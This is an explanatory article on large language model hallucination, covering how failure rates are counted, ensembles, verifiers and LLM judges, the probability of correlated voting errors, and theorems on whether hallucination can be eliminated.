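# Can Ensembles, Verifiers and LLM Judges Bring Hallucination Down to Acceptable Failure Rates?

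## What a hallucination is, how its rate is counted, and the methods meant to reduce it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. When a model produces a plausible statement that is false, researchers call it a hallucination. These errors matter most in fields like medicine, law and finance, where a reader may act on an answer without checking it and systems often produce far more answers than people could review. Developers therefore try to catch the errors automatically by asking a model the same question several times, asking several models, or having a program or a second model check each answer. Published "hallucination rates" for a single model can differ by a factor of 25, so judging how well these methods work requires some care with the numbers.

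### Two kinds of hallucination

Some hallucinations are false statements about the world. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In its example, OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. When asked for his birthday, it gave three different dates, also all wrong. A checker needs some access to the facts to catch this kind of error.

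Other hallucinations misreport a text that the user has supplied. If a tenancy agreement requires 30 days' notice and a model's summary gives 60, the summary contradicts its source. If the summary also mentions a right to sublet that isn't in the agreement, it adds to its source. That counts as a hallucination even where local law allows subletting, because the reader takes the summary for an account of the agreement. A summary can also be supported by its source and still be false, if it accurately repeats a mistake in the agreement. Comparing an output with its source therefore shows whether the source supports it, but not whether it is true.

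A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is either false or unsupported by the supplied source, whatever the cause. Both a wrong date and an invented court case count.

### What the rate is a rate of

A failure rate is the share of delivered outputs that are wrong, so interpreting it requires knowing what counts as an output. Suppose an insurer asks a model 100 questions about the insurer's policies. The model declines 20 and answers 80, making five factual claims in each answer. A reviewer finds 20 false claims, spread over 16 answers.

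The failure rate per claim is 20 out of 400, or 5%. Per attempted question, it is 16 out of 80, or 20%. Per question asked, including those not attempted, it is 16%. If the insurer pastes the answers into eight reports of ten answers each, with two bad answers in every report, the rate per document is 100%. All of these figures are correct, so a vendor who advertises the 5% and a customer who complains about the 100% could be looking at the same output.

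The 20 questions that the model declined are abstentions. A model can abstain by replying that it does not know, and the system around it can abstain by withholding the model's answer or passing the case to a person. The system's yield is the share of inputs for which it delivers an answer, 80% in this example. Failure rate and yield have to appear together, since a system can always lower the first by reducing the second. Say the insurer installs a filter that withholds 30 of the 80 answers, and 12 of those 30 are wrong. That leaves 50 delivered answers, 4 of them wrong. The failure rate per answer has dropped from 20% to 8% and the yield from 80% to 50%, and the filter has withheld 18 correct answers, which are discarded or go to a human reviewer. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in that use.

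Most filters of this kind have an adjustable threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a scoring method gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system flags the answer as a likely hallucination if the score is below the threshold $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ lowers the yield, and it also lowers the failure rate if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones.

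Models differ widely in how often they abstain. OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on only 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A ranking by accuracy would put the older model slightly ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Such rankings are one reason models guess. The newer model's record still looks poor to someone who receives its answers, because it got more than half of the 48% of questions it attempted wrong.

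### The AA-Omniscience test

The most widely quoted current figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test of factual knowledge, which at first had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In October 2026 the firm revised the test, removing questions that were public or had become too easy, adding new ones and fixing faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In the revised version, v1.1, each model answers 3,000 private questions once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The models answer in their own words and without tools, so they cannot look anything up.

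The firm's "hallucination rate" has an unusual denominator. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This measure excludes correct answers and gives the share of the remaining questions on which the model answered wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. It describes how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge. For the insurer's model above, with 16 wrong answers and 20 abstentions, the rate would be 16 out of 36, or 44%, a fifth figure for the same set of answers.

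By this measure, the leading models of autumn 2026 differ widely. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, the setting that lets a model reason longest before it answers. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. GPT-6.2 Astra is thus more likely to guess than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous flagship.

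The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it does not answer correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% hallucination rate does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis ranked the model second on accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it must have scored above Carbon's 58%. It therefore answered at most about a quarter of all questions wrongly. For other models, the firm also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which allows a closer estimate.

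| Model (effort) | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 4% | about 38% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the accuracy, net score or hallucination rate that the firm published. Rounding could shift them by a point or so, or by several points for Fable's hallucination rate. Even so, Fable 5.2 appears to have a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but to give fewer wrong answers. It answers more questions correctly, so fewer remain, but it gives wrong answers to most of those. The tradeoff for Argon's 4% is in the fourth column, which shows that Argon gave no complete answer to about half of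 the questions.

A model that knows very little can also have a low rate, and a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, with the lowest rate, 1%.

Measured rates also depend on the model's settings and the question set. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon in September, before the test was revised, and a month later Argon's rate was 4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. The change in questions is the most likely explanation for Argon's drop, though it is odd that it affected GPT-6 Astra so little. Leaked questions do not seem to distort the results, since Artificial Analysis found that net scores on public and private questions differed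 by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

The September results also show why a single score is not enough to decide which model is more reliable. Argon got 50% right and GPT-6 Astra 63%, but Astra made so many more errors that their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43. In the net score, each wrong answer cancels one right answer. A pharmacist would want errors to count for much more, while someone looking for ideas to check later might hardly mind them.

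Developers' published hallucination rates can differ widely from Artificial Analysis's. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours and then kept revising. Artificial Analysis's figure for the same model that month was 51%. OpenAI had earlier used "rate of hallucination" to mean wrong answers as a share of all questions. By that definition, gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate on SimpleQA was 26%, and it would be 33% by Artificial Analysis's formula.

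### The methods

Bouchard and Chauhan classify methods of detecting hallucinations by the information available to the checker. A method can compare an output with the known correct answer, compare it with a source text, or estimate how uncertain the model was. Comparison with correct answers is mostly used to test a system before release, because in daily use the answers aren't yet known. The methods below must either detect hallucinations without those answers or prevent them.

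Self-consistency is a majority vote within one model. The system puts the same question to the model several times, with enough randomness in the sampling for the answers to differ, and delivers the most common one. The degree of agreement also yields a confidence score. With an original answer $y$ and $m$ further samples $\tilde y_1, \dots, \tilde y_m$, the simplest version is the share of samples that match:

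$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(y = \tilde y_j)$$

The chatbot that gave three different dissertation titles would score zero here, and the system could withhold its answer. If it had given the same wrong title every time, it would have scored a perfect 1. For longer answers, which rarely match word for word, a small language model can check whether two replies contradict each other.

A multi-model ensemble sends the same question to different models, often from different developers, and combines their outputs into one answer, either by a vote or by having another model merge them. Developers hope that models with different training will make different mistakes, so that one model's error stands out when the others agree. Each extra model raises the cost of answering every question, even easy ones.

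A verifier accepts or rejects an existing answer. Some verifiers are ordinary software. A proof checker tests every step of a formal mathematical proof, a unit test runs code and compares the result with the expected one, and a database lookup checks whether a cited court case exists. Other verifiers compare the answer with a source text, which usually comes from retrieval, a search through a collection of documents. The most important property of any verifier is its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. The insurer's filter accepted 4 of 16 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 25%.

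An LLM judge is a language model used as a verifier, with instructions to decide whether an answer is correct or whether a source supports it. The judge may be the model that wrote the answer or a different one, and it may return a yes or no or a score. Some developers use a panel of several judges. Judges are popular largely because they can assess prose that proof checkers and databases cannot, but they are also language models and can be wrong in the same ways.

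Prompt refinement changes the instructions given to a model without changing the model itself. A developer might tell the model to use only the supplied documents, to quote the passage that supports each claim, or to say it does not know when it is unsure. This is the cheapest of these methods to try, and it doesn't require access to the model's inner workings.

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Developers collect or generate questions that provoke false statements, such as questions with a false premise, and train the model further on those questions paired with correct answers or suitable refusals. Most of the expense comes before release, and the benefit depends on how closely the training questions resemble what users later ask.

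Developers often combine several of these methods. Bouchard and Chauhan took a weighted average of different confidence scores, using graded answers to set the weights, and found that the combination usually detected hallucinations better than any single score. They also found that the ranking of the individual methods changed considerably between question sets. Success on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of success on another, and experiments on each method have to show how low it brings the failure rate, on which tasks, how much yield is lost, and how much money it costs.

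## What probability theory says about repeating, voting and judging

When errors are independent, meaning that one wrong answer makes another no more likely, a few repetitions, votes or judges can reduce a failure rate of 10% to well below 1%. This ideal case makes experiments easier to interpret because it shows what the method could achieve. Errors that recur on the same questions are much harder to remove, and some remain however many votes are taken.

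### Repeating the question

Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, start from a task with a fixed input and a definite right answer, such as finding a particular number in a letter. The model attempts the task in a fresh context window, with no trace of its earlier attempts, and gets it right with probability $p$. It therefore gets it wrong with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, two in a row fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, and

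$$P(\text{all } N \text{ attempts are wrong}) = (1-p)^N$$

At $p = 0.9$, three attempts all fail on one task in a thousand. Repetition also helps weak models, as long as $p$ is above zero. On the hardest of the three tasks that Rautenberg and Schippkus tried, a small model picked the right word out of a sentence only 33% of the time. Ten attempts at that rate would all fail about 1.8% of the time.

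A right answer is therefore very probably among the ten attempts. But the user cannot tell which one is right, and picking one at random succeeds with probability $p$, the same as making a single attempt. With a perfect verifier, the system would deliver only right answers and abstain on the few tasks where every attempt failed. Nobody has a perfect verifier for most prose, so Rautenberg and Schippkus use an LLM judge.

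### What a judge lets through

A judge can reject right answers as well as accept wrong ones, so describing it takes a second number besides its false acceptance rate $f$. This is its true acceptance rate $t$, the share of right answers it accepts. Suppose the insurer now has a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$. Of 1,000 answers, 900 are right, and the judge accepts 810 of those. The other 100 are wrong, and it accepts 20. The insurer receives 830 answers, 20 of them wrong, which is a failure rate of about 2.4% per delivered answer. In general,

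$$\text{share of accepted answers that are wrong} = \frac{(1-p)f}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The judge reduces the failure rate from 10% to 2.4%, at a yield of 83%. The insurer can recover most of the lost yield by asking again whenever the judge rejects an answer. A second attempt raises the yield to 97% and a third to 99.5%. But the failure rate stays at 2.4% because each attempt comes from the same model and is checked by the same judge, so an answer accepted on the third attempt is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first.

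Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. If $A = pt + (1-p)f$ is the probability that the judge accepts any one attempt, the system delivers a right answer within $N$ attempts with probability

$$\frac{pt}{A}\left(1-(1-A)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the yield, which approaches 100% as $N$ grows. The fraction in front is the share of accepted answers that are right, which is 97.6% for the insurer and does not depend on $N$. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) concluded in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that no amount of computing can raise accuracy past the limit set by the verifier's false acceptances.

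To lower that limit, the insurer has to improve the model or the judge. The effect is easiest to see in odds:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{right}} \text{ among accepted answers} = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{f}{t}$$

The model produces one wrong answer for every nine right ones, and the judge multiplies those odds by $0.2/0.9$, leaving 2 wrong for every 81 right. Raising $t$ from 0.9 to 1 would reduce the failure rate only from 2.4% to 2.2%, while reducing $f$ from 0.2 to 0.02 would bring it to about 0.25%. The failure rate also depends on the model's accuracy, so a judge's record with one model is a poor guide to its value with another. If the same judge checked a model that was right only half the time, 18% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

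### Majority votes

Voting works without a judge. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, analysed juries that decide by majority. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the conditions for his result, the Condorcet jury theorem. Every voter picks one of exactly two options. All voters have the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is above one half. They vote independently, without influencing each other or responding to a common influence. For an odd number of voters, the majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. If $p$ is below one half, the reverse happens, and larger juries are more likely to be wrong.

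Take five independent answers with $p = 0.9$. The majority is wrong if three, four or all five of them are wrong:

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

That is a failure rate of about 0.86% per question, compared with 10% for a single answer. Three voters would give 2.8% and nine about 0.09%. The failure rate could be even lower on open-ended questions, because the wrong answers may all differ, and then two matching right answers would win the vote.

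The margin of a vote also shows how reliable the result is. With independent voters of equal accuracy, the odds that the majority is right are $(p/(1-p))^d$, where $d$ is the margin. A 3–2 vote has a margin of one, so at $p = 0.9$ the odds are 9 to 1, the same as for a single answer. Nearly all the errors of the five-way vote come from these 3–2 splits, which occur on about 8% of questions. A system that abstained on them would answer the other 92% with a failure rate of about 0.05%.

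Disagreement alone doesn't show that a panel has failed. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Yet on 61% of questions, there are at least two votes on each side. Someone who saw those split votes might trust the panel too little.

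Judges can vote too. Rautenberg and Schippkus propose asking $k$ judges about each answer and accepting it if more than half approve. If the judges err independently and each has $f = 0.2$, a panel of five accepts 5.8% of wrong answers and a panel of nine accepts 2.0%. For any $f$ below one half, a standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, gives an upper limit on the panel's false acceptance rate $F_k$:

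$$F_k \le e^{-2k\left(\frac{1}{2}-f\right)^2}$$

The limit shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. The vote also raises the true acceptance rate from 90% with one judge to 99.9% with nine. The insurer's failure rate per delivered answer would drop from 2.4% to 0.22%, and more judges would reduce it further. Rautenberg and Schippkus conclude that, in principle, repetition and judging can make any task of this kind as reliable as one likes, provided the model sometimes gets it right.

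### The synthetic judge

Rautenberg and Schippkus tested their formulas with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model. In one of their three tasks, the model had to return the sixth word of a ten-word sentence, and it succeeded 46% of the time. They ran the whole procedure 10,000 times, with up to 17 judge votes on each answer, and the results closely matched the formulas.

The judge, however, was a program rather than a language model. The researchers gave it the correct verdict and designed it to report the opposite 25% of the time, at random and independently on each call. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic but gives no evidence about how LLM judges behave.

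Rautenberg and Schippkus argue that the results also show that independence is a suitable assumption, at least for simple tasks like theirs. That is fair for the repeated attempts, although the design nearly guarantees it. When a model attempts one fixed task in fresh contexts, each attempt uses new random draws, so an unlucky draw on one attempt doesn't affect the next. The assumption becomes a problem when $p$ or $f$ is an average over many different questions and answers, as it nearly always is in practice.

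### How averages hide hard cases

A model that is right 90% of the time over a set of questions probably gets most of them right on nearly every attempt and a few wrong on nearly every attempt, rather than getting each one right 90% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a question that the model consistently gets wrong. In data that Iyengar analysed, an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved problems from a mathematics test 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

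Uneven difficulty also changes the effect of retrying with a judge. Suppose 90% of the insurer's questions are easy, with $p = 0.99$, and the other 10% are hard, with $p = 0.09$. The average is still 0.9, and with one attempt per question, 2.4% of the delivered answers are still wrong. But the judge accepts the first answer to most easy questions, so retries go disproportionately to the hard ones, where the model produces about ten wrong answers for each right one. The failure rate per delivered answer rises to 4.5% with up to three attempts and 7.1% with unlimited attempts. If every question were equally hard, it would stay at 2.4%.

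Stroebl and colleagues describe the same effect in programming tasks. It follows that the more attempts an accepted answer took, the more likely it is to be wrong. In the insurer's case, an answer that the judge first accepts on the third attempt is wrong 42% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that in mathematical problems, too, the share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. A system that passes the question to a person after one or two rejections answers fewer questions itself, but the answers it gives up are the least reliable ones.

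Averages are just as misleading for judges. Suppose the judge's false acceptance rate of 0.2 comes from two groups of wrong answers. In 80% of cases the error is easy to spot, and the judge passes the answer on only 5% of calls. The other 20% are plausible enough to pass on 80% of calls. The average is right:

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.2$$

If the judge votes many times on each wrong answer, the majority will reject those with obvious errors but almost certainly accept the plausible ones, because about 80% of calls approve them. With unlimited votes, the judge accepts exactly the 20% of wrong answers that are plausible, so its false acceptance rate is the same as with a single call. The table compares this with the independent case. In both cases, the judge accepts each right answer on 90% of calls.

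| Votes per answer | Wrong answers accepted, if votes are independent | Wrong answers accepted, mixed case | Failure rate per delivered answer, independent | Failure rate per delivered answer, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 18.5% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 18.9% | 0.64% | 2.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 19.6% | 0.22% | 2.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 20% | 0% | 2.2% |

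A developer who measured $f = 0.2$ on a test set and applied the formula for independent votes would expect nine votes to bring the failure rate down to 0.22%. In the mixed case, the actual rate would be almost ten times that. The small improvement from 2.4% comes mainly from accepting more right answers.

Iyengar proves that, in general, as the number of votes grows, the panel's false acceptance rate approaches the share of wrong answers that pass on more than half of all calls. Extra votes lower the share of accepted answers that are right when they raise the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. In Iyengar's example, the model is right 40% of the time. Of its wrong answers, 60% pass on three calls out of four, and the rest pass on one call in twenty. Of its right answers, 90% always pass and 10% never do. With one call, 56% of accepted answers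 are right, but with unlimited calls only 50% are. Real judges can have this weakness. In one set of mathematics answers that Iyengar examined, a third of the wrong ones got past at least six of eight LLM judges.

Requiring a unanimous verdict lets fewer wrong answers through. Five independent judges with $f = 0.2$ would all accept a wrong answer 0.03% of the time. In the mixed case, they would all accept 6.6% of wrong answers, which brings the failure rate to about 1.2% per delivered answer, but the unanimity rule would also reject 41% of right answers. Li and Hai (2026) prove in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that, in their model of correlated judges, the protection from unanimity weakens steadily as the correlation rises.

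A judge's two rates can also shift with the difficulty of the questions. *Variation in Verification* (2025), a study of 15 verifier models in three domains, found that they recognised right answers more often on easier problems, but that difficulty had no systematic effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. Iyengar, however, found a link between difficulty and false acceptance on graduate-level science questions. Rates measured on one batch of questions may therefore be wrong for a harder batch, by an amount that is difficult to predict.

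### Effective votes

The mixed cases have a common structure. Once the question and the answer are fixed, the errors are independent, but over a whole set of questions they pile up on the same items. Correlation measures how strongly they do so. If two models are each wrong with probability $q$ and their errors have correlation $r$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = q^2 + r\,q(1-q)$$

At $q = 0.1$ and $r = 0$, both models are wrong on 1% of questions. At $r = 0.3$, both are wrong on 3.7%, and the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is wrong rises from 10% to 37%.

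Correlation limits how much a larger panel can add. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes, a measure of how far that share strays from its average between one question and the next. For $k$ voters with accuracy $p$ it is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\left(1+(k-1)r\right)$$

For $n$ independent voters, the variance is simply $p(1-p)/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters that would be as informative as the correlated panel:

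$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Nine judges with $r = 0.4$ count as $9/4.2$, or about 2.1 votes. Adding judges hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed $1/r$, which is 2.5 here. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes the formula from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. People from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers, so interviewing ten of them is less informative than interviewing ten people from different neighbourhoods. A correlation of 0.4 is realistic, as Kohli measured an average of 0.39 among nine LLM judges.

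The formula treats all pairs of judges as equally correlated and describes the average vote, so it does not give the failure rate of a majority decision. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock-market predictions by three language models, explains that the result of a three-way vote depends on how often all three models are right together, which correlations between pairs do not determine. Two panels with the same number of effective votes can therefore have different failure rates, and calculating those rates requires a fuller model of how errors cluster.

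### A model of shared difficulty

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, uses a simple one. Each question has its own probability $p$ that a model answers it correctly, which is low for hard questions and high for easy ones. All models on the panel face the same $p$, and given that $p$ they err independently. The values of $p$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1:

$$p \sim \text{Beta}\big(ac,\ (1-a)c\big), \qquad c = \frac{1}{r}-1$$

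Here $a$ is the models' average accuracy and $r$ is the correlation of their errors. When $r$ is close to 0, the curve is a narrow peak around $a$, and all questions are about equally hard. When $r$ is close to 1, nearly every question is one that almost all the models get right or almost all get wrong.

This model lets us redo Condorcet's calculation for correlated voters. *Unanimously Bullish* uses the same distribution and proves that the accuracy of a three-way vote falls steadily as $r$ rises, from $3p^2 - 2p^3$ for independent voters of accuracy $p$ down to $p$, where voting is no better than asking one voter. At 90% accuracy and $r = 0.3$, the majority of three voters is wrong on 7.3% of yes-or-no questions, compared with 2.8% if the voters were independent. The majority of five is wrong on 6.4%, compared with 0.86%. Even with unlimited voters, the majority would be wrong on about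 4.5% of questions, because on those questions each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

The Beta distribution is a convenient choice, and another choice gives different numbers but the same kind of limit. Li and Hai, and also Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, model a hidden factor that pushes all models towards or away from error at once. As the panel grows, its failure rate approaches

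$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ is the correlation of the models' hidden scores, generally a larger number than $r$ for the same panel. At $a = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the limit is about 3.5%. Turkmen and colleagues prove that it applies to the best possible way of combining the answers as well as to a simple majority. If the models are equally accurate and equally correlated, cleverer weighting of their votes cannot get below it.

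A different choice of models can help. Turkmen and colleagues show that if errors were independent, the best panel would always consist of the most accurate models available. When errors are correlated, a somewhat weaker model that fails on different questions may contribute more than a strong one that makes the same mistakes as the rest of the panel.

### The shared-error floor

The calculations so far have been for yes-or-no questions, on which all wrong voters must agree. On open questions, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which reveals at least one error. Voting cannot reveal an error when every model gives the same wrong answer because, as Sasahara and colleagues note, a unanimously wrong panel looks exactly like a unanimously right one from the votes alone.

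Liu calculates how often this happens by adding one more element to the model. Each question has a single tempting wrong answer, such as a common misconception. A model that errs gives this answer with probability $s$, and otherwise gives a wrong answer of its own that no other model shares. For all $M$ models to agree on a wrong answer, all of them have to err and all have to choose the tempting answer. The probability is

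$$\text{shared-error floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)c+j}{c+j}$$

The product is the probability that all $M$ models are wrong. For three models with $a = 0.9$, $s = 0.5$ and independent errors, that probability is $0.1^3$, and the floor is $0.5^3 \times 0.1^3$, or 0.0125% of questions.

With $r = 0.3$, $c$ is about 2.33 and the three factors of the product are 0.1, 0.37 and 0.515. These are the probabilities that the first model errs, that the second errs given that the first has, and that the third errs given that both have. They rise because each error is evidence that the question is hard. All three models are wrong on 1.9% of questions, and multiplying by $0.5^3$ gives a floor of about 0.24%, 19 times the figure for independent errors.

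For an insurer that delivers only unanimous answers, the failure rate per delivered answer would be about 0.30%, at a yield of 79%. This is a large improvement on a single model's 10% and would be good enough for many purposes, but it is well above the 0.017% expected under independence.

Some questions have several tempting wrong answers, so Liu's more general version replaces $s^M$ with the sum $s_1^M + s_2^M + \dots$, where each term is the probability that all the models choose a particular one of those answers, given that they all err. On a test with ten answer options per question, the single-answer version predicted a floor of 41%, the general version predicted 15.5%, and the measured figure was 14%.

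A vote can be run without knowing the correct answers, but estimating the floor requires them, because $a$, $r$ and $s$ all depend on which answers were wrong. Liu finds that a few hundred graded questions are enough for a usable estimate. At a floor of 0.24%, 500 questions would contain only about one shared error, too few to measure the floor directly. The formula instead uses the errors of individual models, and each model would make about 50.

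The formula also uses one average value of $s$ for every question, although some errors are common misconceptions and others are random slips. Suppose that on half the questions every model that errs gives the same wrong answer, and on the other half no two wrong answers match. The average $s$ is still 0.5, but the floor is 0.95%, four times the estimate.

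## Theorems on whether hallucination can be eliminated

Voting cannot remove an error that every model on a panel makes, so it matters whether better training could prevent such errors. Since 2024, computer scientists have published proofs that hallucination is inevitable and a proof that training can make it arbitrarily rare. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the questions, the training data and whether the model has to answer. Most apply to a model that answers from memory alone, and much less to a system that can look up facts, check its answers and abstain.

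### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that every model gets some questions wrong. The proof assumes a simplified world where each question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function $f$. A model is any program that always returns an answer, and it learns from examples of questions with their correct answers. It hallucinates if it still gets at least one question wrong no matter how many examples it has seen.

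The proof uses diagonalization, which Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The models form the rows of a table and the questions form the columns. The correct answers are then chosen so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model is wrong on the second, and so on.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
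|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | no |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. The list can be infinite and can include each model at every stage of its training, so more training data doesn't prevent this. On open-ended questions, the correct answer can differ from several models' answers at once. If the correct answer to the fifth question differs from the first five models' answers, the correct answer to the sixth differs from the first six models' answers, and so on, then every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

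Combining models doesn't eliminate hallucination either, because an ensemble is itself a program, and Xu and colleagues count it as a single model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a second LLM that checks and corrects the first.

The argument is weak in practice because the proof constructs the truth from the models' answers so that those answers are wrong. Real facts, such as the notice period in a tenancy agreement, do not depend on what a model answers. For any one fixed $f$ of the kind in the proof, the program that computes $f$ gets every question right. The theorem shows that no single way of training a model can succeed for every conceivable truth, which is a weaker limit than the paper's title suggests.

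Xu and colleagues consider their theorem inapplicable to models that use outside knowledge, such as a database, because these models receive information about $f$ beyond their training examples. A model with a database attached is still one program, so someone who could choose the truth afterwards could make it wrong too. But a database of court decisions records what the courts actually decided, so the truth can't be chosen afterwards.

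Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, works out what remains of the argument when a system may abstain. In a formal theory of arithmetic rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some statements are provable, some are refutable and some are neither. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. A system that never errs must therefore abstain on some provable or refutable statements. With abstention allowed, the theorem limits the yield rather than the failure rate. This is a worst-case limit, since a stored table could answer any finite list of questions correctly, and Imamura points out that the theorem does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

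### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

The number of questions a model would get wrong is different from the share of users' questions it gets wrong. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on the rest makes infinitely many errors, but users see one only about once in a million questions. A model that is wrong only on question 1 fails half the time.

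Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, base their reply to Xu and colleagues on this difference. They accept that for every model there is some choice of truth for which it errs on infinitely many inputs, and they strengthen the result by constructing a single truth for which every model does so. They then prove that, whatever the truth is, a suitable training algorithm with enough data can push the probability of an error below any level above zero. The proof requires the training questions to come from the same distribution as the users' questions and every training answer to be acceptable.

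Suzuki and colleagues' algorithm, the Rote Memorizer, is deliberately trivial: it stores each training question with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. With enough data, it has already stored nearly every question a user asks. Suzuki and colleagues count a blank as an error unless a blank is an acceptable answer. If a blank counts as an abstention instead, the Rote Memorizer never gives a false answer, and more data only increases the share of questions it answers.

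The theorem's formula requires more than $10^{77}$ training examples to reach a failure rate of 1% with 99% certainty, if just over 99.5% of questions are 50 characters or shorter, written with 26 letters and a space. No algorithm could do much better in the worst case, because the theorem assumes nothing about language or the world, so the answer to one question need not help predict the answer to another. Real facts have patterns, and real models learn from far less data, but the theorem doesn't show how much less would be enough.

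Suzuki and colleagues draw the fairly narrow conclusion that when hallucinations cause practical problems, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. That seems right. They also argue that engineers routinely ignore very unlikely events, as in data compression, though they concede that this depends on the field. A rare error can still be unacceptable if it does enough harm.

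### Why pretraining produces guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain why models invent birthdays, which neither of the arguments above does. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is the *Nature* version of OpenAI's 2025 paper. They trace the problem to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They show that a model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, will make some kinds of error even if the text contains none.

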